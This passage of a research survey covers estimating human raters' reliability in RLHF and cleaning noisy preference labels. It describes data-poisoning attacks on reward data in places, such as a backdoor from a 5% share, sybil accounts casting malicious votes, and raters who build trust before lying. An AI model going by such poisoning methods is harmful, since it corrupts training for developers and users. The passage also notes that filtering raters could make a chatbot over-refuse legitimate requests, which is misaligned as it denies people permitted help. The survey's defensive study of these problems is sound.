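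Very low scores are also informative, because someone who is guessing would get all 20 two-choice questions wrong only about once in a million attempts. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) explains that someone who is nearly always wrong has either misunderstood the task or is acting maliciously. It gives the example of workers who ticked "junk mail" when the instructions asked them to tick normal mail. Reversing such workers' answers can recover accurate data.

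Many platforms also let employers filter workers by the share of their past work that customers approved. Kashima's team point out that this doesn't help with new workers, and that approval for one kind of task may be a poor predictor of how well a worker does another.

None of these checks would reliably stop a rater who lies about only one subject. A hotel owner could answer every gold question about history or programming honestly and still lie about hotels. To catch this, the company would need gold questions about hotels, and would have to know in advance that someone might lie about that subject.

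### Who decides which answer is right?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to help train its InstructGPT models. As a test, candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the writing, but didn't apply these cutoffs strictly.

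A strict 75% cutoff might have excluded some of the researchers. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, which the paper cites, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Although the task was different, this suggests that careful people can disagree about a quarter of the time.

The contractors who passed the screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. So there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent. But the researchers hired the second group for another purpose, and they designed the screening partly to find people good at recognising sensitive content.

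In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic identified the roughly 20 most active MTurk workers, who had produced about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the chatbot were, and did not filter raters by the quality of their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well would also be good judges of answers. The quality of the writing was easy to check by reading, but they did not test the guess.

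The figure Wu cites, 63% agreement with researchers, comes from this project. Its raters also often preferred answers with broken web links, a mistake that gold questions about such links would have caught. Relying on so few people also gave each one a lot of influence. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, they average 4% each, close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for a backdoor in their experiment.

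Bai and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, so the high failure rate on MTurk in 2026 doesn't cast doubt on their data. But a company recruiting there the same way today would need much stronger checks.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right check depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the company's designers, it makes sense to test whether they agree with the designers. Ouyang and colleagues said they were training the model on their own preferences, so their screening fits this role. If raters provide evidence about facts, agreement among them is a useful sign. But if they represent the public, the company shouldn't screen them with gold questions it wrote itself, because it would be removing people for holding views it had asked them to represent.

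Suppose six of the 20 gold questions are really about values, and a rater disagrees with the company on all six. That rater can score at most 14 and will fail a test with a pass mark of 15, however careful they are. A company that wants to learn what different people value should keep such questions out of its competence tests.

### Monitoring and second review

More recent accounts of how suppliers check raters come mainly from journalists, workers and company spokespeople. Mercor starts with a video interview conducted by an AI system and asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Those it hires must install time-tracking software, which is meant to ensure that they work the hours they bill for and don't use AI to do the judging.

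*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026) describes a worker, Katya, who had to agree to a background check. Other workers later reviewed what her group produced.

Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Since it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, this rate would imply between 1.5 and 3 million applicants, which helps explain why a machine conducts the interviews. But a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the interview selects good raters. Bianet found people with doctorates who had failed to get work and could see no pattern in who succeeded.

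An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers on OpenAI projects to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI detectors, because these "are not reliable". It also bans reviewers from using AI themselves, even to translate or correct their comments.

Early evidence suggests that detectors often miss AI-written text. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) found that a commercial detector recognised only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. They also cite a detection rate of 26% for OpenAI's own detector at the time. Newer detectors may be better, but they also have to recognise text from newer models.

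Human reviewers are not clearly better. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people recognised AI-written texts only 40.45% of the time. One of the contractors Cox interviewed said that when colleagues posted work and asked whether it was AI, the answer was usually yes. This doesn't show that the answers were right, because people would mostly post work that already looked suspicious and might never find out who had written it.

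Veselovsky and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text for one specific task, and it was about 99% accurate in tests. They used it to examine 46 summaries of medical abstracts that 44 MTurk workers had written for $1 each. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved AI, depending on how strict they made the detector. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals were wide, at 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and 31% to 61% for the higher. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a task that was tedious for people but easy for a chatbot, so the figures may not apply to other work.

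Telling people not to use AI doesn't always stop them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later work by Veselovsky and others, up to 24% of participants used it despite being asked not to. Some people use it only to translate instructions or improve their grammar. A company has to decide whether to allow this, since it affects the rating much less than letting a chatbot choose the answer.

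These results are about written work. For a preference comparison there may be only a click to review, so a reviewer has to judge the same pair as the rater. If honest raters agree with the reviewer 73% of the time and guessers 50%, one disagreement is almost no evidence of guessing. Even over 50 shared pairs, requiring at least 31 agreements would pass about 6% of guessers and fail about 3% of honest raters. A contractor who copies a chatbot's choices may agree with the reviewer as often as an honest rater does.

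### False accusations and loss of privacy

The share of accusations that are false can vary widely with how common cheating is, even when the test is the same. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 12 of the 200 Prolific respondents failed at least one of the five tests. If 2.4% of honest people fail, about five of those 12 were probably honest. On MTurk, 41 of 100 respondents failed, and by the same calculation one or two of them would be honest. These estimates are rough because the 2.4% rate comes from five people.

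Repeating a test makes an honest contractor more likely to fail at least once. If a company tested its contractors every month and dismissed anyone who failed, about 25% of the honest ones would lose their jobs within a year, assuming the errors were independent. A single failure is therefore a reason to investigate a contractor, but a poor reason to dismiss one.

According to the document that Cox obtained, reviewers must not explain why they suspect someone of using AI, because an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. That is a good reason for the rule, but the secrecy makes it harder for innocent contractors to defend themselves, since they don't know what the accusation is based on.

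One way to check is to watch the contractor do a few tasks live. Rilla and colleagues say supervised sessions offer the strongest verification but take much more staff time. Asking the contractor to explain earlier ratings would take less time but be less reliable. In Wu's experiment, people gave specific reasons for choices they hadn't made, and an honest rater might not remember their reasons.

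Monitoring also intrudes on the privacy of contractors who never come under suspicion. Software that tracks their work may run on a personal computer that also contains private messages or work for other clients. Rilla and colleagues raise similar concerns about audio and video recording. A company could reduce the intrusion by recording only what happens inside its own rating website, but it would then learn less about whether the contractor was using a chatbot elsewhere.

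### Users whom nobody hired

Most of these checks can't be used on people who rate their own chatbot conversations. They haven't had an interview or signed a contract, and they would have little reason to answer gold questions. The company can look at an account's history and limit how much influence its ratings have.

Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from each user account. They had about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model, so one account could supply no more than about 0.6% of them. This cap limited how much one customer could affect the mix of subjects, but paid contractors ranked the answers.

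If a similar cap applied to votes, a share of 0.6% would be well below the 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. But a cap of 200 would let a single account cast all the malicious votes Hillel and colleagues needed. With a cap of ten, the attacker would need 20 accounts. However, a strict cap discards sincere feedback from the most active users, who may know the chatbot's faults best.

Checking account history has a similar drawback, because ignoring votes from new accounts would make an attack slower to prepare but would also exclude honest newcomers. A company could make extra accounts harder to get by requiring proof of identity before it counted anyone's votes. But it would then have to link real names to accounts in which people may have discussed their health or marriage, and people whose conversations were the most private would have the most reason to refuse.

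## How can a rater's reliability be estimated without knowing the right answers?

Gold questions work only where the company already knows the answer, and for most comparisons nobody does. But if several people rate the same pairs, their pattern of agreement gives some information about who is more accurate.

### Scoring raters against one another

The classic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate in patients' records when the true entries are unknown. For raters who choose between answers A and B, the method is a loop:

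1. Guess the right answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often they match the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to raters with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 says A, and two raters with accuracies of 0.6 say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the raters make independent mistakes, the two possibilities compare as follows:

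A is right: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B is right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The majority chose B, but A has a probability of 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8 of being correct. This calculation in effect weights each rater's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The weight is 2.2 for the first rater and 0.4 for each of the others.

Nobody knows these accuracies at the start. If the three raters answer thousands of questions, the first will match the majority 82% of the time and the others 76%. The scores are close because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority. With these weights, the loop still gives A a probability of only 31% in the disputed case. The next round lowers the scores to 78% and 70% and raises A's probability to 41%. A becomes more likely than B in the sixth round, and its probability then rises gradually towards 80%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as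 "slow but sure".

It works because the best rater agrees with each of the other two on 58% of questions, while they agree with each other on only 52%. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would produce exactly these rates, but so would accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with every answer reversed. Agreement alone can't distinguish between these cases, so the loop relies on most raters being right more often than not.

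The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which helps with a rater who spots every harmful reply but also flags many harmless ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models by estimating the raters' error rates together with the preferences behind their conflicting choices, then adjusting how strongly each comparison affects training.

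### A reliability term for each rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the usual probability of preferring A to B, rater k chooses A with probability

ηₖP + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − P)

where ηₖ is the chance that the rater reports the true preference. This is the earlier formula for random flips, with a different flip rate for each rater. A rater with η = 0.5 has no effect on the scores, and the model reverses the choices of one with η near 0.

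The researchers simulated 100 raters who made 4,000 judgements about 100 items. The table shows how many pairs of items each method ranked in the right order.

| Raters' average η | Standard Bradley-Terry | Reliability terms, starting with η = 1 for everyone | Reliability terms, starting from five gold questions per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
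| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When the raters' average reliability was 0.5, individual raters still ranged from good to bad, so the model could rely on some and reverse the judgments of others. When most raters were wrong more often than right, it produced the reversed ranking and treated the honest minority as liars. Giving each rater five gold questions, whose answers were already known, was enough to correct the ranking.

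The same problem affects reward models. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust value that can be negative, and points out that flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value fits the data equally well. A policy trained on the flipped rewards would pursue whatever the experts wanted it to avoid.

Chen's team also tested their model on real judgements. They asked 624 people in the US and Canada which of two texts was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. With the same settings, the reliability terms raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%. The gain was small, but these raters were already fairly good, so there was less to correct.

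Other models multiply the reward difference by a number for each rater, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* does with a commitment level from 0 to 1. The choice of model matters most for obvious cases. Suppose a perfectly reliable rater would choose A 99% of the time. A rater who flips 20% of their answers at random would choose it 79% of the time, while one with a commitment level of 0.5 would choose it 91% of the time. Random flipping fits a rater who sometimes clicks without reading, while a lower commitment level fits one who reads everything but finds close calls hard. A commitment level that can't go below 0 also can't represent a rater who is usually wrong.

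### Teachers who say "right" or "wrong"

A person who teaches a robot live may simply say "right" or "wrong" after an action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each signal as a statement about whether the action was the best one available, instead of turning it into a reward. Let C be the teacher's consistency, meaning the probability that a signal is correct, and let d be the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action. If the action was as likely as not to be the best one beforehand, the probability that it is the best is now

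Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With d = 2, this is 0.94 for a teacher with C = 0.8 and 0.06 for one with C = 0.2. A teacher who is usually wrong is therefore as informative as one who is usually right, provided the robot knows C. When C is 0.5, the result is 0.5 no matter how many signals the teacher gives.

The robot multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience. Suppose it is choosing between two cupboards, and its experience gives the left one a 30% chance of being right. If C = 0.8 and the teacher has signalled "right" two more times than "wrong" for that cupboard, the chance would rise to 87%.

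Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with simulated teachers in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, when the teacher was right only 55% of the time, policy shaping did about as well as an agent that learned without a teacher, while three other methods did worse. The setup gave policy shaping an advantage, because the researchers supplied it with the true value of C but had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback.

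They also tested policy shaping with the wrong value of C. When C was 0.8 but the agent assumed 0.55, it gained almost nothing from the teacher. Assuming a perfect teacher sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. An agent that assumes C = 1 will rule out an action after a single mistaken "wrong", unless a later "right" cancels it.

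The formula also assumes that each signal refers to the action just taken. Sophie's teachers often rewarded what they hoped the robot would do next, so the formula would have underestimated their consistency.

### Using the task's own reward as a check

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C for each of several teachers during training. Their method resembles the Dawid-Skene loop, but the agent also learns from the game's reward, so it has some evidence about which actions are good that doesn't depend on the teachers.

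Suppose a teacher has said "right" three times and "wrong" once about an action, and the agent currently thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is the best one. The estimate of C for that action is

(0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7

If the agent had instead thought the chance was 10%, the estimate would have been 0.3. The agent then updates its view of the action based on the teacher's consistency, repeats the calculation, and averages the results over the situations it encounters.

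The researchers simulated eight teachers in Pac-Man with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9, each responding to 20% of actions. The estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did alone or when it assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every teacher. In separate tests with one teacher, a teacher with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8. When two such teachers disagree, their answers can even support the same conclusion. If an action has even odds of being the best, and the teacher with 0.8 says "right" while the one with 0.2 says "wrong", the chance that it is the best rises to 94%.

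The game's reward solves the problem of reversed answers, for which Chen and colleagues needed gold questions. But a chatbot whose reward comes from raters has no such check. If engineers have specified a reward badly, a teacher who objects to the resulting behaviour will also seem unreliable. Yamagata and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers consider whether the reward is at fault when a teacher gets a low reliability estimate.

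A single value of C also hides differences between situations. Someone might know how a robot should pick things up but not where they belong. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate trust separately for each state, from up to three signals:

- whether the person keeps giving the same advice there;
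- how the best total reward after following it compares with the best and worst totals so far;
- whether the person hesitates or looks unsure.

The robot sets its trust to the lowest of these scores. For example, advice that was the same in eight of the last ten cases scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 for consistency, so trust can't be higher than 0.6 even if the rewards were excellent.

In a simulated grid with bad advice in one state, the first two signals helped when the bad advice varied. When it was the same every time, the agent learned more slowly than it did without advice. The consistency made the advice look trustworthy, and the agent couldn't learn otherwise from the rewards until it had found something better on its own. Adding a simulated sign of hesitation fixed this, but only because the researchers assumed that bad advice usually came with hesitation.

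Their experiments with 28 people suggest that this assumption often fails. In one task, the robot had to sort objects by weight, but their colours matched the labels on the boxes, which encouraged people to sort by colour. When people got no feedback on the results, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81), although many of their choices were wrong. In another task, people took longer over unfamiliar objects. Hesitation therefore seems to show when people feel unsure, but it doesn't help detect mistakes they make confidently.

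### Copying, good records and too little overlap

Estimates based on agreement are most misleading when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the two weaker raters in the first example both copy the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every question and with the careful rater on 58%. The loop will score the two copiers at 100% and the careful rater at 58%. A rater who checks facts could also get a low score if everyone else trusts a confident tone.

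Kashima and colleagues list extensions of the method that allow for groups of raters and correlations between them. These could reduce the weight of the copiers, but two excellent raters would also agree nearly all the time. To tell copiers from excellent raters, the company would need evidence from outside the pair, such as gold questions or other raters it knows work independently.

A rater can also defeat the method by building up a good record first. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of 980 ordinary comparisons and lies about all 20 that concern a particular hotel. Their overall accuracy is still 93%, so their vote has a weight of 2.6, compared with 1.4 for an honest rater who is 80% accurate. Each lie therefore counts nearly twice as much as the honest rater's answer. Estimating reliability separately for each subject could reduce this problem, but each estimate would rest on far fewer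 answers.

Even when raters are honest, the estimates need a lot of data. With 100 shared questions, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish 58% from 52% reliably. With 1,000, it is about 1.6 points. The basic Dawid-Skene method can't estimate reliability when only one person answers each question, because it relies on comparing different people's answers to the same question.

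A Bradley-Terry model with reliability terms can estimate raters' reliability without repeated pairs if the same items keep appearing. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues got about 95% of the order right by spreading 4,000 judgements over 4,000 randomly chosen pairs, with one rater per pair. They got only about 80% right when 20 raters judged each of 200 pairs. But there were only 100 items, so each appeared about 80 times. A chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison, and the reward model then has to link comparisons by giving similar answers similar scores. If it scores them badly, its errors can be mistaken for the rater's.

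A few early mistakes are weak evidence of a new rater's ability. *PEBS* (2026) therefore uses partial pooling, which combines each rater's own record with what is typical of the group. For example, if raters average 80% and the company gives this average the weight of 20 answers, someone who gets three of their first five right has an estimated accuracy of (3 + 16) / 25 = 76%, rather than the 60% their own record alone would give. The rater's own record counts for more as it grows.

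A company can also learn about raters by choosing what to ask them next. Chen and colleagues found in a simulation that when their system never chose questions to test raters, its ranking improved quickly and then got worse, because it kept sending bad raters pairs to compare. But too much testing used up judgements that could have improved the ranking.

### The reliable minority

The most serious objection to these methods is that they can mistake a difference of opinion for a lack of skill. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer detailed ones. The loop will start from the majority vote, treat the short answer as the right one, and give the minority a score of zero. A model with reliability terms may then reverse the minority's choices and count them as extra support for short answers.

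The two groups would usually agree on most questions. If they differ on 30% of them, the minority will score about 70% and the majority nearly 100%. The minority's votes then count for less on every question, including factual ones that they always get right. Students who need to hear about the Pell Grant could lose influence this way just because most raters don't need the information.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring reliability by how consistent raters are with themselves. Besides using the repeated and reworded questions described earlier, a company could swap the order of the answers or compare a rater's related choices. It could then give less weight in training to raters who are inconsistent, while those with unusual but settled views would keep full weight.

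The company would still have to decide how to combine the checks. A rater who scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.3 on the fourth has an average of 0.75 but a minimum of 0.3. Using the minimum makes sense if failing any one check means the rater's choices are meaningless, but it is harsh on someone who was only confused by one rewording. Self-consistency checks also do not identify raters who are consistently wrong.

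### When is disagreement an error?

No calculation based only on raters' choices can determine whether a minority is mistaken or wants something different. The answer depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: standing in for the designers, providing evidence, or exercising authority on the public's behalf. Raters who provide evidence may do so about facts or about a community's views, and disagreement means something different in each case.

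| Raters' role | Coyne's example | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins for the designers | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | A rater is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about facts | Is its advice on the dose of a medicine correct? | At least one rater is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | The community may be divided |
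| Authority | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | People want different things, and neither side need be wrong |

Dawid and Skene's method suits the question about medicine because that question has a right answer. It can also work for stand-ins, although the designers could overrule any rater they disagree with. For a community's views, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage on each side, since a 60–40 split is what the company wants to know. Weighting raters by agreement would push that split towards the majority.

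The wording of a question can change the rater's role. Raters asked "Do you find this offensive?" report their own views, so the company needs a representative group. If they are asked "Would most people find this offensive?", a poll could check their answers, and some raters may be better than others at predicting the result. It would then be reasonable to weight raters by accuracy.

The election example is less obvious, because there is a fact about who won. Coyne treats it as a question of authority because the raters are judging whether the chatbot should take a position, which raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to be bound by their decision. Coyne calls the neglect of minority preferences where they matter ethically "majoritarian collapse", and suggests it can happen when a company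 treats representatives as stand-ins and averages out their differences as noise. Checking for random clicking would still be appropriate, because a rater who hasn't read the question isn't representing anyone.

Companies often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean by the company's standards, the community's or their own. This may partly explain why raters agree so little, though Coyne does not test it. If so, a rater with a low reliability score might only have understood the job differently.

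Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, and processing each according to its own role. A rater with unpopular political views would then keep full weight on medical questions. This costs more, and the company still has to decide how much each quality counts when an accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne leaves that question open but notes that raters could help decide it in any of the same roles.

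## Can bad feedback be cleaned out or tolerated in training?

A reliability score describes a rater, but careful raters also make mistakes, and developers often train on public datasets whose raters they can't identify or question again. Developers can still look for suspect comparisons and remove them or reverse their labels, or they can keep the data unchanged and train in a way that allows for errors.

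### Removing or reversing suspect labels

One way to find suspect labels is to check them against a reward model. If the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one, either the label or the model's scoring is probably wrong.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets of human and AI-generated preferences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset with DPO, then scored its answers with a separate reward model.

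The table shows four of the methods. Two use six public reward models and treat a label as wrong if more than half of the models score the rejected answer higher. The other two use eight reward models trained on the dataset itself and treat the labels with the lowest average margins as wrong.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, remove | Committee, reverse | Own models, remove | Own models, reverse |
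|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

Removing labels by majority vote of the committee gave the best score on all four datasets. Most other methods were unreliable. Across the whole study, reversing labels did worse than no cleaning in 17 of 20 tests, and removing data did worse in 13 of 32.

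Reversing suspect labels is riskier than removing them because it turns every correct label flagged by mistake into an error. If 60 of 100 suspect labels are wrong, reversing them all fixes 60 errors but introduces 40 new ones, while removing them all gets rid of the 60 errors but loses 40 correct labels. If only 40 are wrong, reversing them all raises the number of errors from 40 to 60, and removing them all discards more correct labels than wrong ones.

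When Yeh and Li removed only the labels that all six models opposed, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27. The majority vote removed those same labels and more, but scored 8.48. Label quality alone can't easily explain this difference, so the scores may vary a lot between training runs. A reward model may also favour data that other reward models selected. GPT-4o, as a second judge, rated the majority-vote model's answers at least as good as the uncleaned model's in 65% to 77% of cases, counting ties.

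*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed the labels that the model contradicted, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. It reports that training with these labels reversed worked better on both datasets. Yeh and Li's similar method did worse than no cleaning on HH-RLHF, so the benefit seems to depend on details such as the cutoff and the measure of success.

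Checking labels against a reward model works best when errors are random, because the model can learn the right pattern from the majority of labels. If most raters favour longer answers, a model trained on their labels will score longer answers higher and flag the raters who picked a shorter, better one. A committee of outside models helps only if its members don't share the bias.

A newer method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, its average estimate was 47% for the flipped labels and 20% for the others. It would give a flipped label a higher estimate than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

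That is well above chance, but untouched labels outnumbered flipped ones four to one. In 1,000 comparisons, the estimates would add up to about 95 errors among the 200 flipped labels and 158 among the 800 untouched ones. Some of the untouched labels may already have been wrong, but a method that acts on these estimates will still change many good labels.

Feedback cleaned for one model may also not suit another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that the value of a comparison depends on the model and training method as well as the comparison itself.

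### Tracing a model's errors back to labels

Influence functions look for harmful labels by their effects. They estimate how much a reward model's error on trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on all the labels.
2. Measure its error on a small set of comparisons with trusted labels.
3. For each training label, calculate which way it pushes the model and whether a push in that direction raises or lowers the error.
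4. Inspect, remove or reverse the labels that raise the error most.

The third step uses the formula

influence = −gᵥ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of the training loss on label i, gᵥ is the slope of the loss on the trusted set, and H measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the model. A positive influence means the label is harmful.

Suppose a simple reward model has one setting, the extra reward for a longer answer. In every pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and raters choose the longer one half the time, so the setting is 0 and H is 0.25. A label that favours the longer answer has a slope of −0.5. If the trusted comparisons all favour the shorter answer, their slope is 0.5, and the label's influence is −0.5 × (−0.5) / 0.25 = +1. A label that favours the shorter answer has an influence of −1.

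This model would flag every label that favours a longer answer, even when the longer answer was better. A real reward model has millions of parameters and can tell some of these cases apart, but which labels it flags still depends on what the trusted comparisons favour.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and used 2,629 comparisons with concise preferred answers as the trusted set. Given one flipped label and one untouched label, the method ranked the flipped one as more harmful 80% of the time. In a similar test with sycophantic answers, it did so 71% of the time. Simpler statistical detectors scored about 60%.

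Even at 80%, most flagged labels can be good. A detector of this quality might catch 70% of the flipped labels and wrongly flag 25% of the others, which in this dataset would be about 690 flipped labels and 3,500 good ones.

The top of the ranking is more reliable. The researchers applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels, without adding any errors, and had people check the 100 labels it ranked most harmful. They judged 47 to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were wrong. Reversing the top 100 would fix 47 labels but break 38, so sending them to a second rater would make more sense.

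As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the trusted set came from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Developers also have to know which bias they are looking for. If the people who label the trusted set have the same bias as the raters, the method will treat biased labels as helpful.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Developers can also remove raters instead of individual labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, the majority harm verdict reversed on 18.6% of the prompts.

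They grouped the prompts by type of harm, then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a type and across a random selection of that rater's scores. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew groups of five raters, separately from all raters, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. They then took each group's majority verdict on whether the harm score was above 50 out of 100.

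The more consistent half of the raters reached a different verdict from the full group on 17 prompts, and the less consistent half did so on 11. The experiment didn't include a random half, so it's unclear how many verdicts would change from dropping raters in general.

The experiment therefore shows a change but not an improvement. To show improvement, researchers would need a standard that doesn't come from the same ratings, such as expert judgements of actual harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

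The measure can also make raters who draw careful distinctions look inconsistent. Prompts about cruelty to animals, for example, can range from mild to extreme. A rater who scores the mild ones 30 and the extreme ones 95 will vary more within that type of prompt than a rater who scores them all 90.

Since the more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, keeping only their ratings would probably make a chatbot refuse more requests. It might refuse to help someone sabotage a reactor, but it might also refuse to explain how security researchers look for weaknesses in software.

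Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter would not obviously remove any one social group. It could still remove a point of view by excluding people who consider fewer things harmful.

Repeating questions is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add 5% to a $5,000 budget. But if a rater repeats their earlier choice 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore usually enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank the other raters.

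### Filtering users' reactions

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested filtering over several weeks of training. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated users in an online store. Each night it trained on the attempts that a filter accepted. The filter was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but not the result.

One version of the filter often misclassified thanks for a failed attempt, such as "thank you so much for trying", as approval. In three of its five runs, the model trained on these failed attempts on the first night and then mostly stopped completing purchases.

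A stricter version of the filter first checked whether the user's reaction gave a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of reactions where users gave up or complained politely for success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised only 59% of users' plain acceptances, down from 70%. The test favoured the stricter filter because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one the earlier version had misclassified.

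After two weeks, four of the five runs with the stricter filter scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by a model that learned from true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. The filter accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from true outcomes. Having too few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this.

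A filter also can't supply information that users lack. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database. The filter correctly classified their thanks as positive feedback, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Developers can instead keep every label and change the loss, the number that training minimises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. Let L(A over B) be the loss when the label favours A, and L(B over A) the loss when it favours B.

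If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, ordinary training pulls the scores too close together. The remedy is a corrected loss, L*, whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. When the true label favours A, this means

(1 − e)L*(A over B) + eL*(B over A) = L(A over B)

and when it favours B,

(1 − e)L*(B over A) + eL*(A over B) = L(B over A)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, eliminates L*(B over A) and gives

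L*(A over B) = [(1 − e)L(A over B) − eL(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for DPO, under the name Robust DPO. If e is 0.2, a label for A counts as 1.33 labels for A minus 0.33 of a label for B. If the model gives A a 90% chance, the ordinary loss is 0.11 for a label that favours A and 2.30 for one that favours B, and the corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.04. If A is the true choice, 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, so the corrected losses average 0.11, which is the ordinary loss for a label that favours A.

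The correction restores the size of the reward differences but not the information lost to the flips, so training still needs more comparisons. At e = 0.45, each label counts as 5.5 labels one way and 4.5 the other, so a few chance errors can have a large effect. At e = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

### When the flip rate is unknown or varies

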